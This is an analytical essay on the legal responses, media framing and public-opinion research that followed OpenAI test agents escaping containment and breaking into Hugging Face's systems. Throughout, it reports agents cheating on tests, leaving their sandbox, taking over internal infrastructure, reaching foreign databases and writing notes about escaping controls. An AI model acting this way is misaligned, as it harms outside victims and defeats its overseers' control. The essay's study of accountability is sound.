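Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew the intruder was OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, later decided not to sue and publicly asked OpenAI for computing power instead. Prosecutors can bring a case without the victim's help, but only a victim can sue under the federal hacking law, so his decision left the simplest civil claim unused.

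The FBI had not publicly announced any investigation by 24 September, according to Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, though it may have been investigating quietly. The week before, its director, Kash Patel, had told a congressional hearing that the bureau should pursue people who create rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". That is narrower than the law, under which the test is whether somebody intended the access, regardless of why they built the tool.

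Patel added that the government could not punish people who made something lawfully if a criminal then took it and changed it. His remark did not cover a developer whose own test goes wrong, as in OpenAI's case, where nobody had taken or changed the models. Todd Blanche, the Attorney General, spoke more broadly, saying the Justice Department would investigate "if anyone associated with AI violates criminal law".

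Former officials who spoke to Tucker disagreed about how broadly existing law could apply. Michael Zweiback, who once led a cybercrime section in the Los Angeles US attorney's office, thought prosecutors could use existing statutes against a company that tested its agents recklessly, and might have to decide whether to make an example of one. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, thought it would be hard to attribute an agent's intention to its developer. Raj's view fits the main hacking law better, because that law's recklessness standard applies to the damage and not to the access.

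Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared the developers to someone who owns a tiger and leaves its cage unlocked, though he was not sure that the models were that dangerous. The comparison suits a claim for compensation better than a criminal charge, because courts have long made keepers of wild animals pay for injuries regardless of intent.

### Requests for evidence

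State officials acted sooner than federal ones. By 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, 15 state attorneys general had told the company to preserve every record of the intrusion. Stan (2026) reports in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* that they specifically asked for any notes an agent had left "for future versions of itself" about escaping OpenAI's controls. Such notes could be evidence of what the agent was trying to do, but in a lawsuit against OpenAI, it would matter more whether the company's staff could have read them in time.

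A preservation letter usually means that the sender is considering a lawsuit, though it does not accuse anyone of a particular offence. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes a model that, according to the coalition, operated without adequate safeguards or oversight and allegedly gained unauthorized access to several networks. It also says OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. That is misleading, because most of the agents ran on a prototype OpenAI never meant to release. A reader could easily conclude that the company had put a dangerous product on the market.

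Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation in September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that AI developers were asking for an exemption from liability and that he opposed it. Neither action required deciding whether the intrusions were attacks.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, began a wider investigation over the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). The agency confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026).

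The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them, even if the company believed the claim was true. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Neither test depends on what an agent was trying to do. But the FTC would need to connect the intrusions to consumers, which is easier where Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded the email addresses of a company's users than where OpenAI's agents copied a company's private code.

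### A private suit under California's hacking law

On 29 September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in a California state court. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the suit relies on the state's computer crime statute, Penal Code section 502. LASST alleges that OpenAI knowingly and without permission accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused someone to access them, took data, and introduced a "computer contaminant". OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

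LASST's claim is the most direct attempt to treat the intrusion as OpenAI's own hacking. The phrase about causing access helps LASST because it could cover a company that started the agents without choosing their target. LASST also cites Civil Code section 1714.46, the recent California law that stops defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the group's position that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents".

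But removing that defence does not prove that OpenAI acted *knowingly*. LASST argues that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control and failed to restrain them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI's own report supports part of this, since it shows that staff knew agents had taken over the package service. It does not show that anyone knew the agents were inside Hugging Face, and the statute probably requires that knowledge.

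LASST must also show that it is entitled to sue. Section 502 gives a civil claim to the owner or lessee of the affected computer or data, which here is Hugging Face.

### California against OpenAI

The office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena around the end of the month, according to its *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it controls. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), citing the BBC, reports that this appeared to be the first suit by a US state over the intrusion.

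*Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from the California Attorney General's Office, cites two laws. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Civil Code section 3494 lets public officials sue to end a public nuisance, which is something that harms or endangers the community at large. Traditional examples are a blocked road and a polluted river.

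The state's first claim is that OpenAI misled its customers and the public. It alleges that OpenAI assured them it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, in sandboxes strong enough to hold them, but broke its own policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. California courts require proof only that a company's statements were likely to deceive, not that the company meant to deceive anyone. The claim could therefore succeed even if the agents had harmed nobody, with the break-in serving as evidence that the statements were false.

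The state can cite OpenAI's admission that it did not run its monitors on the July evaluation. Much of the case will depend on what the company had promised. The state says in its own complaint that OpenAI puts safeguards into its public models and removes them for experiments, so OpenAI could argue that some of its assurances applied only to the public models.

The nuisance claim comes closer to requiring a guilty mind, because the state has to prove that OpenAI knew of a danger. That is much easier than proving that OpenAI intended to enter Hugging Face. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint makers liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing that it was hazardous. That precedent may be why the state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI "knowingly" developed models without adequate safeguards and tested models "it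 knew to be dangerous". YAC News' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face AI agent attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI had rated both models as high capability under its own risk policy.

The plaintiff may find it harder to show that there is still a nuisance to stop. Lead paint stays on a wall until someone removes it, but the agents lost access to Hugging Face on 13 July. According to the complaint, the danger is OpenAI's continuing tests, and any product that relies on a computer or an internet connection could be at risk next time. A court might find that too speculative. Courts in other states have resisted broad uses of nuisance law, and in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply it to a company's sale of opioids.

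According to YAC News, the state wants an injunction, an order to end the nuisance, restitution, the surrender of profits and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would come to

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which is negligible for a company of OpenAI's size. Counting misleading statements could produce far more. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under the state's consumer laws, counted by its deceptive communications about surgical mesh. The deception claim could therefore cost OpenAI more than any count of intrusions, though the injunction may matter most, since it could change how the company tests its models.

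### Eighty losses of control

The complaint alleges that OpenAI "recently admitted" to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. YAC News reports that OpenAI had made 27 such incidents public. If both figures refer to the same kind of incident, OpenAI had publicly disclosed roughly a third of them.

The number of public incidents may not be comparable with the number of losses of control, because one incident could include several. A loss of control could also be anything from an agent posting notes on an internal service to one entering a foreign database. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said most of the cases it had identified were of low severity, with limited or no impact. His statement would still be true if five cases out of 80 were serious. The OpenAI figure also can't be compared with Anthropic's six runs, because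 Anthropic counted only break-ins.

The state also alleges in its complaint that OpenAI's agents attacked trusted informational websites, databases of widely used code and foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. It accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by refusing to provide details of all the incidents it knew about. The state says the company responded to subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

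OpenAI denies being uncooperative. In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), Pusateri pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published and to its stronger safeguards. He complained that the state was singling out OpenAI when all the leading developers had found the same problem. The comparison is accurate and may persuade people that the problem is not peculiar to OpenAI, but it does little to answer the deception claim, which concerns OpenAI's own statements.

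### Whose attack the complaint describes

In its complaint, the state calls the event an attack by the company, in phrases such as "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face". It mocks "science fiction fantasies of ‘rogue’ AI systems run amok" and calls the event "entirely foreseeable", in a passage that Johnson (2026) quotes at length in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. But the state also describes the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure as an attack, and OpenAI would have attacked itself if every attack by the agents were the company's. The state uses the word for what the agents did, and then chooses whom to hold responsible.

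This lets the state avoid deciding what the agents intended. Bonta called the models "a dangerous product", and a product can be dangerous without intending harm. In its complaint, the state also accuses the models of "malicious" behaviour, though neither of its two claims depends on that word. The accusation goes further than the published evidence, since Wijk and colleagues found no sign that the agents wanted to damage Hugging Face.

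The question of whether OpenAI could have foreseen the intrusion is harder to avoid. The complaint alleges that the company "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had left the test environment. The difference matters because ignoring a warning means having noticed it, while missing one may only be careless. OpenAI's report describes some of each, since responders noticed the warning of 27 June but senior staff apparently never connected it with the others. It is fair to call another escape after 5 July "foreseeable", but "entirely" overstates the case, at least for an escape that ended in another company's production servers.

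The table shows what each action would need if it went to court.

| Action | Theory | Authorization | Autonomy | Intent or knowledge | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal prosecution, prioritized by the executive order | Computer crime | Must be absent | No separate rule | A person or company must intend the access | Depends on the offence |
| Letter from 15 states | None chosen yet; suggests a breach of safety duties | Alleged to be absent | Not decisive | Not yet specified | Not yet specified |
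| FTC inquiry | Deceptive or unfair practices | Not required | Irrelevant | Not required | Required for unfairness |
| LASST's suit | California computer crime statute | Must be absent | Cannot be a defence | OpenAI must have acted knowingly | Damage or loss to the owner |
| California's suit, first claim | Deception and unfair competition | Not required | Irrelevant | Not required for deception | Not required for penalties |
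| California's suit, second claim | Public nuisance | Not required | Relevant to the danger | Knowledge of the danger | A substantial danger or injury to the public |

None of these authorities has had to decide whether an agent can intend anything. Federal officials ask about the people who made the agent, California treats it as a product, and LASST relies on a statute written to stop defendants from blaming it. No one has brought a case for negligence towards Hugging Face, because the company chose not to bring one.

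### Would a foreign company have been treated differently?

Some critics argue that if a foreign company's agent had done the same thing, the United States would have called it a hostile actor. No case is similar enough to prove this, but several offer useful comparisons.

In December 2024 the Treasury Department imposed sanctions on Sichuan Silence, a private Chinese security company, and one of its employees, Guan Tianfeng, over the compromise of about 81,000 firewalls in April 2020. The Justice Department charged Guan with conspiracy. American authorities were willing to name a foreign firm and its employee, but they alleged that Guan had deliberately planted malicious software in strangers' firewalls to steal data, so the case offers little guidance on how they would treat an accident.

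NotPetya, destructive software that Russian military officers released in Ukraine in 2017, is a closer comparison in one respect because, like OpenAI's agents, it went beyond its targets, spreading to companies around the world. The United States charged six officers in 2020. Even if they had not meant it to spread so far, they had meant to attack somebody, whereas the agents' targets belonged to OpenAI.

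A 2010 routing incident that may have been a mistake is a better comparison. For about 18 minutes that April, the state-owned operator China Telecom announced faulty internet routes that could send American and other foreign traffic through China. The company denied hijacking anything, and many engineers thought the cause was a configuration error. A commission that advises Congress on China could not establish intent but still reported the event as a security concern. In 2020, federal agencies asked the communications regulator to revoke the company's licence to operate in the United States, partly because the company had the opportunity to misroute American communications. The regulator revoked it the following year. The agencies had several other reasons, so it is unclear how much this type of event contributed, but the possibility of an innocent explanation evidently did not keep the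 company from losing its licence.

Britain's AISI is part of a foreign government, and one of its agents tried to plant malicious code through GitHub, an American site. Yet in the published accounts, nobody in Washington treats Britain as hostile. AISI's agents did no known harm, though, and Britain is a close ally.

These cases suggest that the critics are probably right about a Chinese developer but probably wrong about a British one. Some of the difference in treatment would be reasonable, because American officials can subpoena OpenAI and sue it in San Francisco but would have little means of checking a Chinese company's claim that it had only been running a test. Officials also have a 2015 sanctions order that they cannot use against an American developer. It covers foreign hacking that has "the purpose or effect" of certain serious harms, so the government can punish a foreign company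 without proving what it intended. The harm must amount to a significant threat to the country, however, and the Hugging Face intrusion may not qualify.

During the five days between Hugging Face's first notice and OpenAI's announcement, nobody outside OpenAI knew where the intruder came from, and Hugging Face treated it as an adversary. This suggests that an unidentified intruder gets little benefit of the doubt.

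American agents have also reached foreign governments. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, mentions a breach of Australian government websites involving OpenAI. Because OpenAI is a foreign company in Australia, the Australian government's response tests the critics' claim more directly than any American case does, although this test, too, is only between allies.

### What the record cannot show about cause

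California blames OpenAI's internal culture, alleging that the company puts growth and the quick development of models ahead of "safety and accountability". No court has yet examined this allegation, and the state pleads its facts "based on information and belief", which means it does not claim to know them first-hand. The culture may well have contributed to OpenAI's failure. But AISI, which sells no models and has no commercial growth to pursue, also gave capable agents an open connection and monitored them too little, so a failure of this kind can happen without commercial pressure.

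The missing monitors are a better candidate, because OpenAI thinks its current monitors would have raised an alert in time. But an alert helps only if staff act on it, and they did not stop the run in response to the alert of 27 June. Training that rewarded cheating, tasks that nobody could solve and a shared package service also contributed, and too little has been published to determine how much each factor mattered.

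Officials' reasons for choosing the cases they did are also uncertain. No prosecution has been announced, perhaps because intent is difficult to prove, because the administration is reluctant to regulate AI developers, or because an investigation is still secret. California may have chosen deception and nuisance because they describe what it thinks OpenAI did wrong, or because they are easier to prove than hacking. Court-ordered disclosure could at least settle some questions about OpenAI, including who approved the restart of its tests on 7 July and what that person had been told.

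## How the choice of words affects blame and public opinion

In its complaint against OpenAI, California mocked talk of "rogue" AI, presumably because its lawyers thought the word would lead people to blame the models instead of the company. But some people who call the models rogue still blame OpenAI. Commentators have described the intrusion into Hugging Face in at least five other ways, which imply different views of who is at fault.

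### Six descriptions of one event

News reports made the word "rogue" familiar. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), an Associated Press story, compares the event to science fiction. CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026) reported that a model "went rogue". Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told the Associated Press that people should take the event as a "warning shot" and not make models smarter. According to *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026), the United Nations' scientific panel on AI also saw an early warning of loss of control, but called for incident reporting like that in aviation and medicine.

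Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, objects to the word "rogue". "Its way out of it was to cheat, basically," he told Stokel-Walker. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research accepts the word if it means only that the behaviour went far beyond what OpenAI intended, and not that the model developed malicious goals. The two men disagree mostly about what "rogue" means. Hobbhahn doesn't use the word to excuse OpenAI, and added, "You have to be able to contain it." Similarly, people call Nick Leeson a rogue trader because his hidden losses brought down Barings Bank in 1995, but they also blame the bank for failing to supervise him.

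Bruce Schneier, a security expert, calls the event an attack and blames OpenAI. He asked why the company isn't being charged under the federal hacking law, and said the same conduct by a Chinese company's model would be "an international crisis". In *the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, calls it the first cyber attack "conceived, designed, and executed by AI", but she does not propose holding the AI responsible. She criticizes governments for concentrating on testing models before release while companies use more advanced ones internally with little oversight. She wants developers to run the pre-release tests regularly on their best internal models, perhaps every quarter. In the longer run, she suggests borrowing from finance, where some regulators work inside the offices of major banks.

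Above the Law makes the case for an accident by comparing OpenAI's test to a crash test, since removing a car's brakes to run one is not automatically a crime. OpenAI did not tell the models to attack Hugging Face, and it tried to keep them contained. The comparison works well for the decision to switch off the filters but less well for the restart on 7 July, when staff knew that agents had already taken over an internal service. If a test car had just broken through a fence, the carmaker would be expected to do more than repair the fence before the next test.

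Woodward prefers the word "cheating", which accurately describes the agents' aim. Hugging Face also concluded in its timeline that the agents were trying to cheat. But cheating on a test normally wrongs the examiner and the other candidates. Hugging Face was neither, so the word leaves out the harm to the company, which had to rebuild its machines.

Security professionals often blamed the event on human error. Dan Guido of the security company Trail of Bits called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off", and Jake Williams of IANS Research suspected a failure of control in OpenAI's testing lab. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) quotes both and largely agrees with them. Stephen Casper of Harvard told Stokel-Walker he was surprised to learn that OpenAI had only recently begun monitoring an agent's whole sequence of actions instead of judging each step separately.

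The last way to describe the event is as marketing. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that OpenAI has always told a story about how dangerous its models are, "which their investors read as a story of how powerful" they are. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Martin Alderson asks in the title of a commentary, which Willison linked to on 23 July, whether the event was a runaway agent or "a very bad marketing stunt".

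The claim that OpenAI staged the break-in is implausible, since Hugging Face discovered the break-in and called in law enforcement before anyone had named OpenAI. Klonick, a law professor, rejects the claim and quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who rejects it too. She argues that OpenAI described its own failure flatteringly, as the work of models so capable that they broke out. She calls the announcement an apology that "doubles as an advertisement", and notes that OpenAI brought Hugging Face into a programme that gives it access to the same models for defence. Her criticism of the July announcement is fair, but it fits the August report less well, because OpenAI disclosed there that its staff had let a test continue after a security alert, which few companies would advertise.

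| Description | Who uses it | Whom they hold responsible | A fact that fits it badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | ABC News; Hobbhahn, in a limited sense | The models; for Hobbhahn, also OpenAI | The agents were still trying to do well on OpenAI's test |
| Attack | Schneier; Toner | OpenAI for Schneier; for Toner, also gaps in oversight | Nobody has found a wish to damage Hugging Face |
| Accident | Above the Law | Nobody, at least under criminal law | OpenAI had seen agents break its network rules before |
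| Cheating on a test | Woodward | The people who let it get that far | The main victim was not part of the test |
| Human error | Guido and Williams | OpenAI's testers and engineers | Some agents wrote that they lacked permission |
| Marketing | Thickstun | Executives seeking investment | The victim made the event public first |

### Whether the description decides the remedy

Klonick thinks the choice of description matters because it steers legislators. She borrows the term "criti-hype" from the historian Lee Vinsel, who uses it for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims about its own products. Describing the problem as an overpowerful machine makes a kill switch look like the answer, while describing it as a company that cut corners points to more ordinary measures, namely mandatory incident reports, independent audits of containment, security standards for testing labs and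 liability for harm to outsiders. She concludes that the models escaped "because someone left the door open", which is literally true of Irregular's exercises but not of OpenAI's sandbox.

The evidence that word choice influenced Congress is weaker than Klonick suggests. Representative Ted Lieu said that "Powerful AI systems can go rogue" when he presented his kill switch bill, but the draft predates the first public news of the intrusion, so the word "rogue" may have helped him promote the bill but cannot have given him the idea. Toner is another counterexample, because she describes the AI as an attacker, the kind of language Klonick distrusts, and still proposes much the same remedy as Klonick, which is more oversight of what companies do internally.

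### The same AI as a tool or an agent

The closest experiment on whether wording changes whom people blame is about AI-generated art. In 2018 the auction house Christie's sold a portrait generated by an algorithm for $432,500 and said in its publicity that an artificial intelligence had created it. Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, gave about 320 people a story about making such a picture. The story described the AI either as a tool that a human artist used or as an artist that acted independently. It ended either with the picture selling at a prestigious auction or with the picture breaking copyright law and leading to a fine.

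Readers of the agent version held the AI more responsible and the human artist less. They also held the technologist, who had written the learning algorithm, more responsible. Epstein and colleagues report these differences as t-statistics, which can be converted into a standard effect size, d, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations:

d ≈ 2t / √df

where df, the degrees of freedom, is roughly the number of participants. This gives about 0.29 for the AI (t = 2.59), 0.36 for the technologist (t = 3.16) and −0.39 for the artist (t = −3.38). These effects are modest. With d at 0.29, a random reader of the agent version would hold the AI more responsible than a random reader of the tool version about 58% of the time.

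Some of the blame therefore moved from the person using the AI to the person who built it, rather than to the machine. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI both built and used the AI, so such a shift would leave the blame within the company. It would matter more in AISI's test, because AISI ran a model that Anthropic had built. Calling Claude Mythos 5 an agent that acted by itself might then shift blame from AISI to Anthropic.

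Epstein and colleagues acknowledge a problem with attributing this effect to wording. The agent version used more human language, but it also described an AI that did more by itself. Readers may reasonably have responded to that difference in the facts.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, came closer to isolating the effect of wording. They rewrote published articles about language models and recommendation systems in two versions with the same content. For example, one version mentioned how models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other mentioned "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading seven or eight pages, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI by how responsible they were for various harms. After exclusions, the sample included 718 people who read one of these versions and another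 97 who read articles about catastrophic risks from AI.

Human-like language made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. When they combined the data for the two technologies, the results supported "no effect" on 12 of 13 measures, including all three responsibility rankings, and were inconclusive on the other. The articles about catastrophe did change some opinions. The data fitted a change in readers' view of AI's effect on society about 147,000 times better than no change, and a fall in their confidence in safety testing about 37 times better. But these articles apparently did not change how readers ranked the responsibility of users and developers.

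This result does not fit well with the common worry that companies could evade blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks, warns of this but also says that controlled and long-term studies are still needed. Hou and colleagues measured effects only immediately after one reading. They caution that a small effect could build up with repetition, or matter when millions of people read the same thing.

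The two experiments are compatible if a word shifts blame mainly by leading readers to infer a fact. "Think" adds little to an article that already explains how a model works, but "attack" could add a lot to a headline, because a reader who knows nothing else may infer that somebody wanted to do harm. This explanation is untested, but it suggests that labels matter most when readers have little other information.

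### Whether people think a machine can be reckless

Kneer and Stuart, in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), found that many people think a robot can be reckless, so Anthropic's finding of "recklessness" in its models may mean something to the public. Their 347 American participants read about Jarvis, a robot that manages a company's potato fields. Jarvis uses a new fertilizer despite being aware of a 20% chance that it will pollute the groundwater. The story came in six versions, which combined three levels of sophistication with two outcomes, one harmless and one in which many people fell ill. The simplest Jarvis had no concept of pollution or human health. The middle one had both and could reason about what people think, and the most advanced also had something like emotions.

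Participants judged recklessness by rating how far the robot, Jarvis, "knew" that it was putting people at risk. The robot's sophistication accounted for about 35% of the variation in these ratings (a partial eta squared of 0.347) and about 13% of the variation in blame. Most of the change came between the simplest robot and the middle one, and giving the robot emotions had no significant further effect. Whether anyone fell ill did not significantly affect how much participants blamed the robot.

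The effect on judgments of the company that owned Jarvis was much smaller. Participants thought it less wrong to rely on a more sophisticated robot, but sophistication explained only about 7% of the variation in those ratings. It explained under 2% of the variation in blame, and that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055). Kneer and Stuart nevertheless conclude that people blame the owner less when the robot is more sophisticated. Their data are weak evidence for this and much stronger evidence that people will blame a machine.

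Putting "knew" in quotation marks may not help. In a related experiment, Stuart and Kneer (2021) gave participants the option of saying that a robot knew something only in a metaphorical sense, and most did not take it. Their paper, *Guilty Artificial Minds*, also reports the surprising result that people were less willing to blame a robot when the outcome was bad. This might support choosing between "incident" and "attack" according to the harm done, but nobody has established why the participants answered as they did.

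### Experiments with a hacked bank

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied a case much closer to the events of 2026. About 160 British and American participants each read one version of a story in which an AI hacked hundreds of bank accounts after talking with a user called Henry Brown, and then rated blame from 0 to 100. In one version, Brown told the AI to break into the bank. In another, he asked it only to "generate money quickly" and the AI chose to hack. In a third, the AI chose both the goal of getting money and the hacking.

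| Version | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the hacking | 87 | 47 |
| The user chose the goal, and the AI chose the hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both | 49 | 73 |

The first two versions differ greatly (d = 1.36 for the user and 0.86 for the AI). Once the AI had chosen the method, who had chosen the goal made no further difference. OpenAI's test falls between the first two versions because the company told its agents to hack but did not choose Hugging Face as the target.

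In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the developer. In one version, the user had ordered the hack, and the developer had released the AI even though its tests had shown that the AI could suggest attacks on banks. Participants gave the user 88, the developer 78 and the AI 49. In the other, the user had only asked for money, and the developer had not tested the AI adequately. Participants judged the developer about as harshly in both. California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" warnings, and this result suggests that the public may not care much which it did. But the user's conduct also differed between the two versions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the developer's conduct.

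Describing the AI in more detail also changed how much people blamed the user. For a user who had only asked for money, blame fell from 50 to 28 when Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. The two groups took part in separate experiments, so differences between the participants may explain some of the gap. Still, describing 700 agents running on two models may make the people behind them look less responsible than describing one system would.

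These experiments mostly vary the events rather than the words used to describe them. Participants learned who chose the hacking and responded sensibly to that information. Carro and Lagnado also note that they did not study red teaming, and that participants might blame someone different if told that an instruction was part of a red-teaming exercise.

### Polls before and after July

Quinnipiac University asked the same question before and after the intrusions. In March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, reports 53%. If each poll reached about 1,000 people, chance alone could easily produce the two-point difference. The 11-point rise came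 before anyone had heard of the intrusions. However, the question may be a poor measure of their effect, because a break-in at Hugging Face had little to do with most people's daily lives.

In the September poll, which included questions closer to the subject, 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When asked to choose, 52% worried more about humans using AI to do harm and 33% more about autonomous agents doing harm. Agents were not the greater fear, despite months of headlines about rogue AI. And 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Quinnipiac's press release mentions "recent warnings about rogue AI agents" in its introduction, but not in its description of the question.

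Other polls that autumn found similar unease. Bull (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported on 8 October that 64% of respondents to an AP-NORC poll held that view. In Quinnipiac's poll a week earlier, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down, for a total of 77%. The 13-point gap may reflect the different questions rather than a change in opinion, because AP-NORC asked about the present pace and Quinnipiac asked what companies should do. For the same reason, a "before" figure from one pollster cannot be compared with an "after" figure from another to measure a change in opinion.

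Journalists' wording also affects how poll results come across. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026), published on 18 September, covered a Politico poll in which most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity. People can believe that without being terrified, and only 38% told Quinnipiac they were "very" concerned about survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) described its own poll that month more calmly, saying Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

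Several surveys from earlier in the year could serve as baselines. Program for Public Consultation (2026) questioned 2,509 people in February, Fox News (2026) polled 1,001 registered voters in April, and AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) covers 1,007 likely voters in June. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) survey is the best timed, as it questioned 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July and finished two days before OpenAI's announcement. Repeating its questions word for word would show whether opinion had changed since, but not why, because the same months brought many other disclosures, new federal rules and continuing worries about jobs.

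None of the poll results reported here are about the intrusions themselves, and none come from polls that described the same event to different respondents using different labels. The results therefore provide little evidence of how the event affected opinion, and they cannot show whether the word "attack" had a separate effect.

### The experiment nobody has run

No published experiment appears to compare "attack" with "test incident" for the same event, but one would be fairly easy to run. Participants could read about the accounting firm from the earlier example, with invented names so that their opinions of OpenAI don't affect their answers. Four groups would read the same facts, with the event described as an "attack", a "test incident", an "intrusion" or the work of a "rogue AI". Half of each group would also read that staff had seen an agent do the same thing a month earlier and had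 changed nothing. Everyone would then rate how much the agent, the tester and the developer were to blame, and say whether they supported a prosecution or new reporting rules.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d between two labels, each label needs about

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

readers. For an effect as large as those Epstein and colleagues found, about 0.3, that is roughly 175 readers per label, or 700 in all. For an effect of 0.2 it is 392 per label, or nearly 1,600 in all, which is still within reach of an ordinary online study.

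Including the ignored warning would allow a comparison between its effect on blame and the label's. Suppose that changing "test incident" to "attack" raised the tester's blame by 4 points out of 100, while the ignored warning raised it by 30. Companies and their critics would then be arguing over the less important factor. If the numbers were reversed, regulators would have good reason to keep the word "attack" out of their reporting forms.

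The researchers should also ask readers what they inferred, such as whether the agent wanted to hurt the firm. If "attack" raises blame only among readers who inferred malice, one sentence explaining the agent's actual aim might cancel the effect. A second group could read only a headline, without that explanation. A pollster could run a simpler version by asking half of a national sample about "a cyberattack by AI agents" and the other half about "an incident during an AI safety test", keeping the rest of the wording the same.
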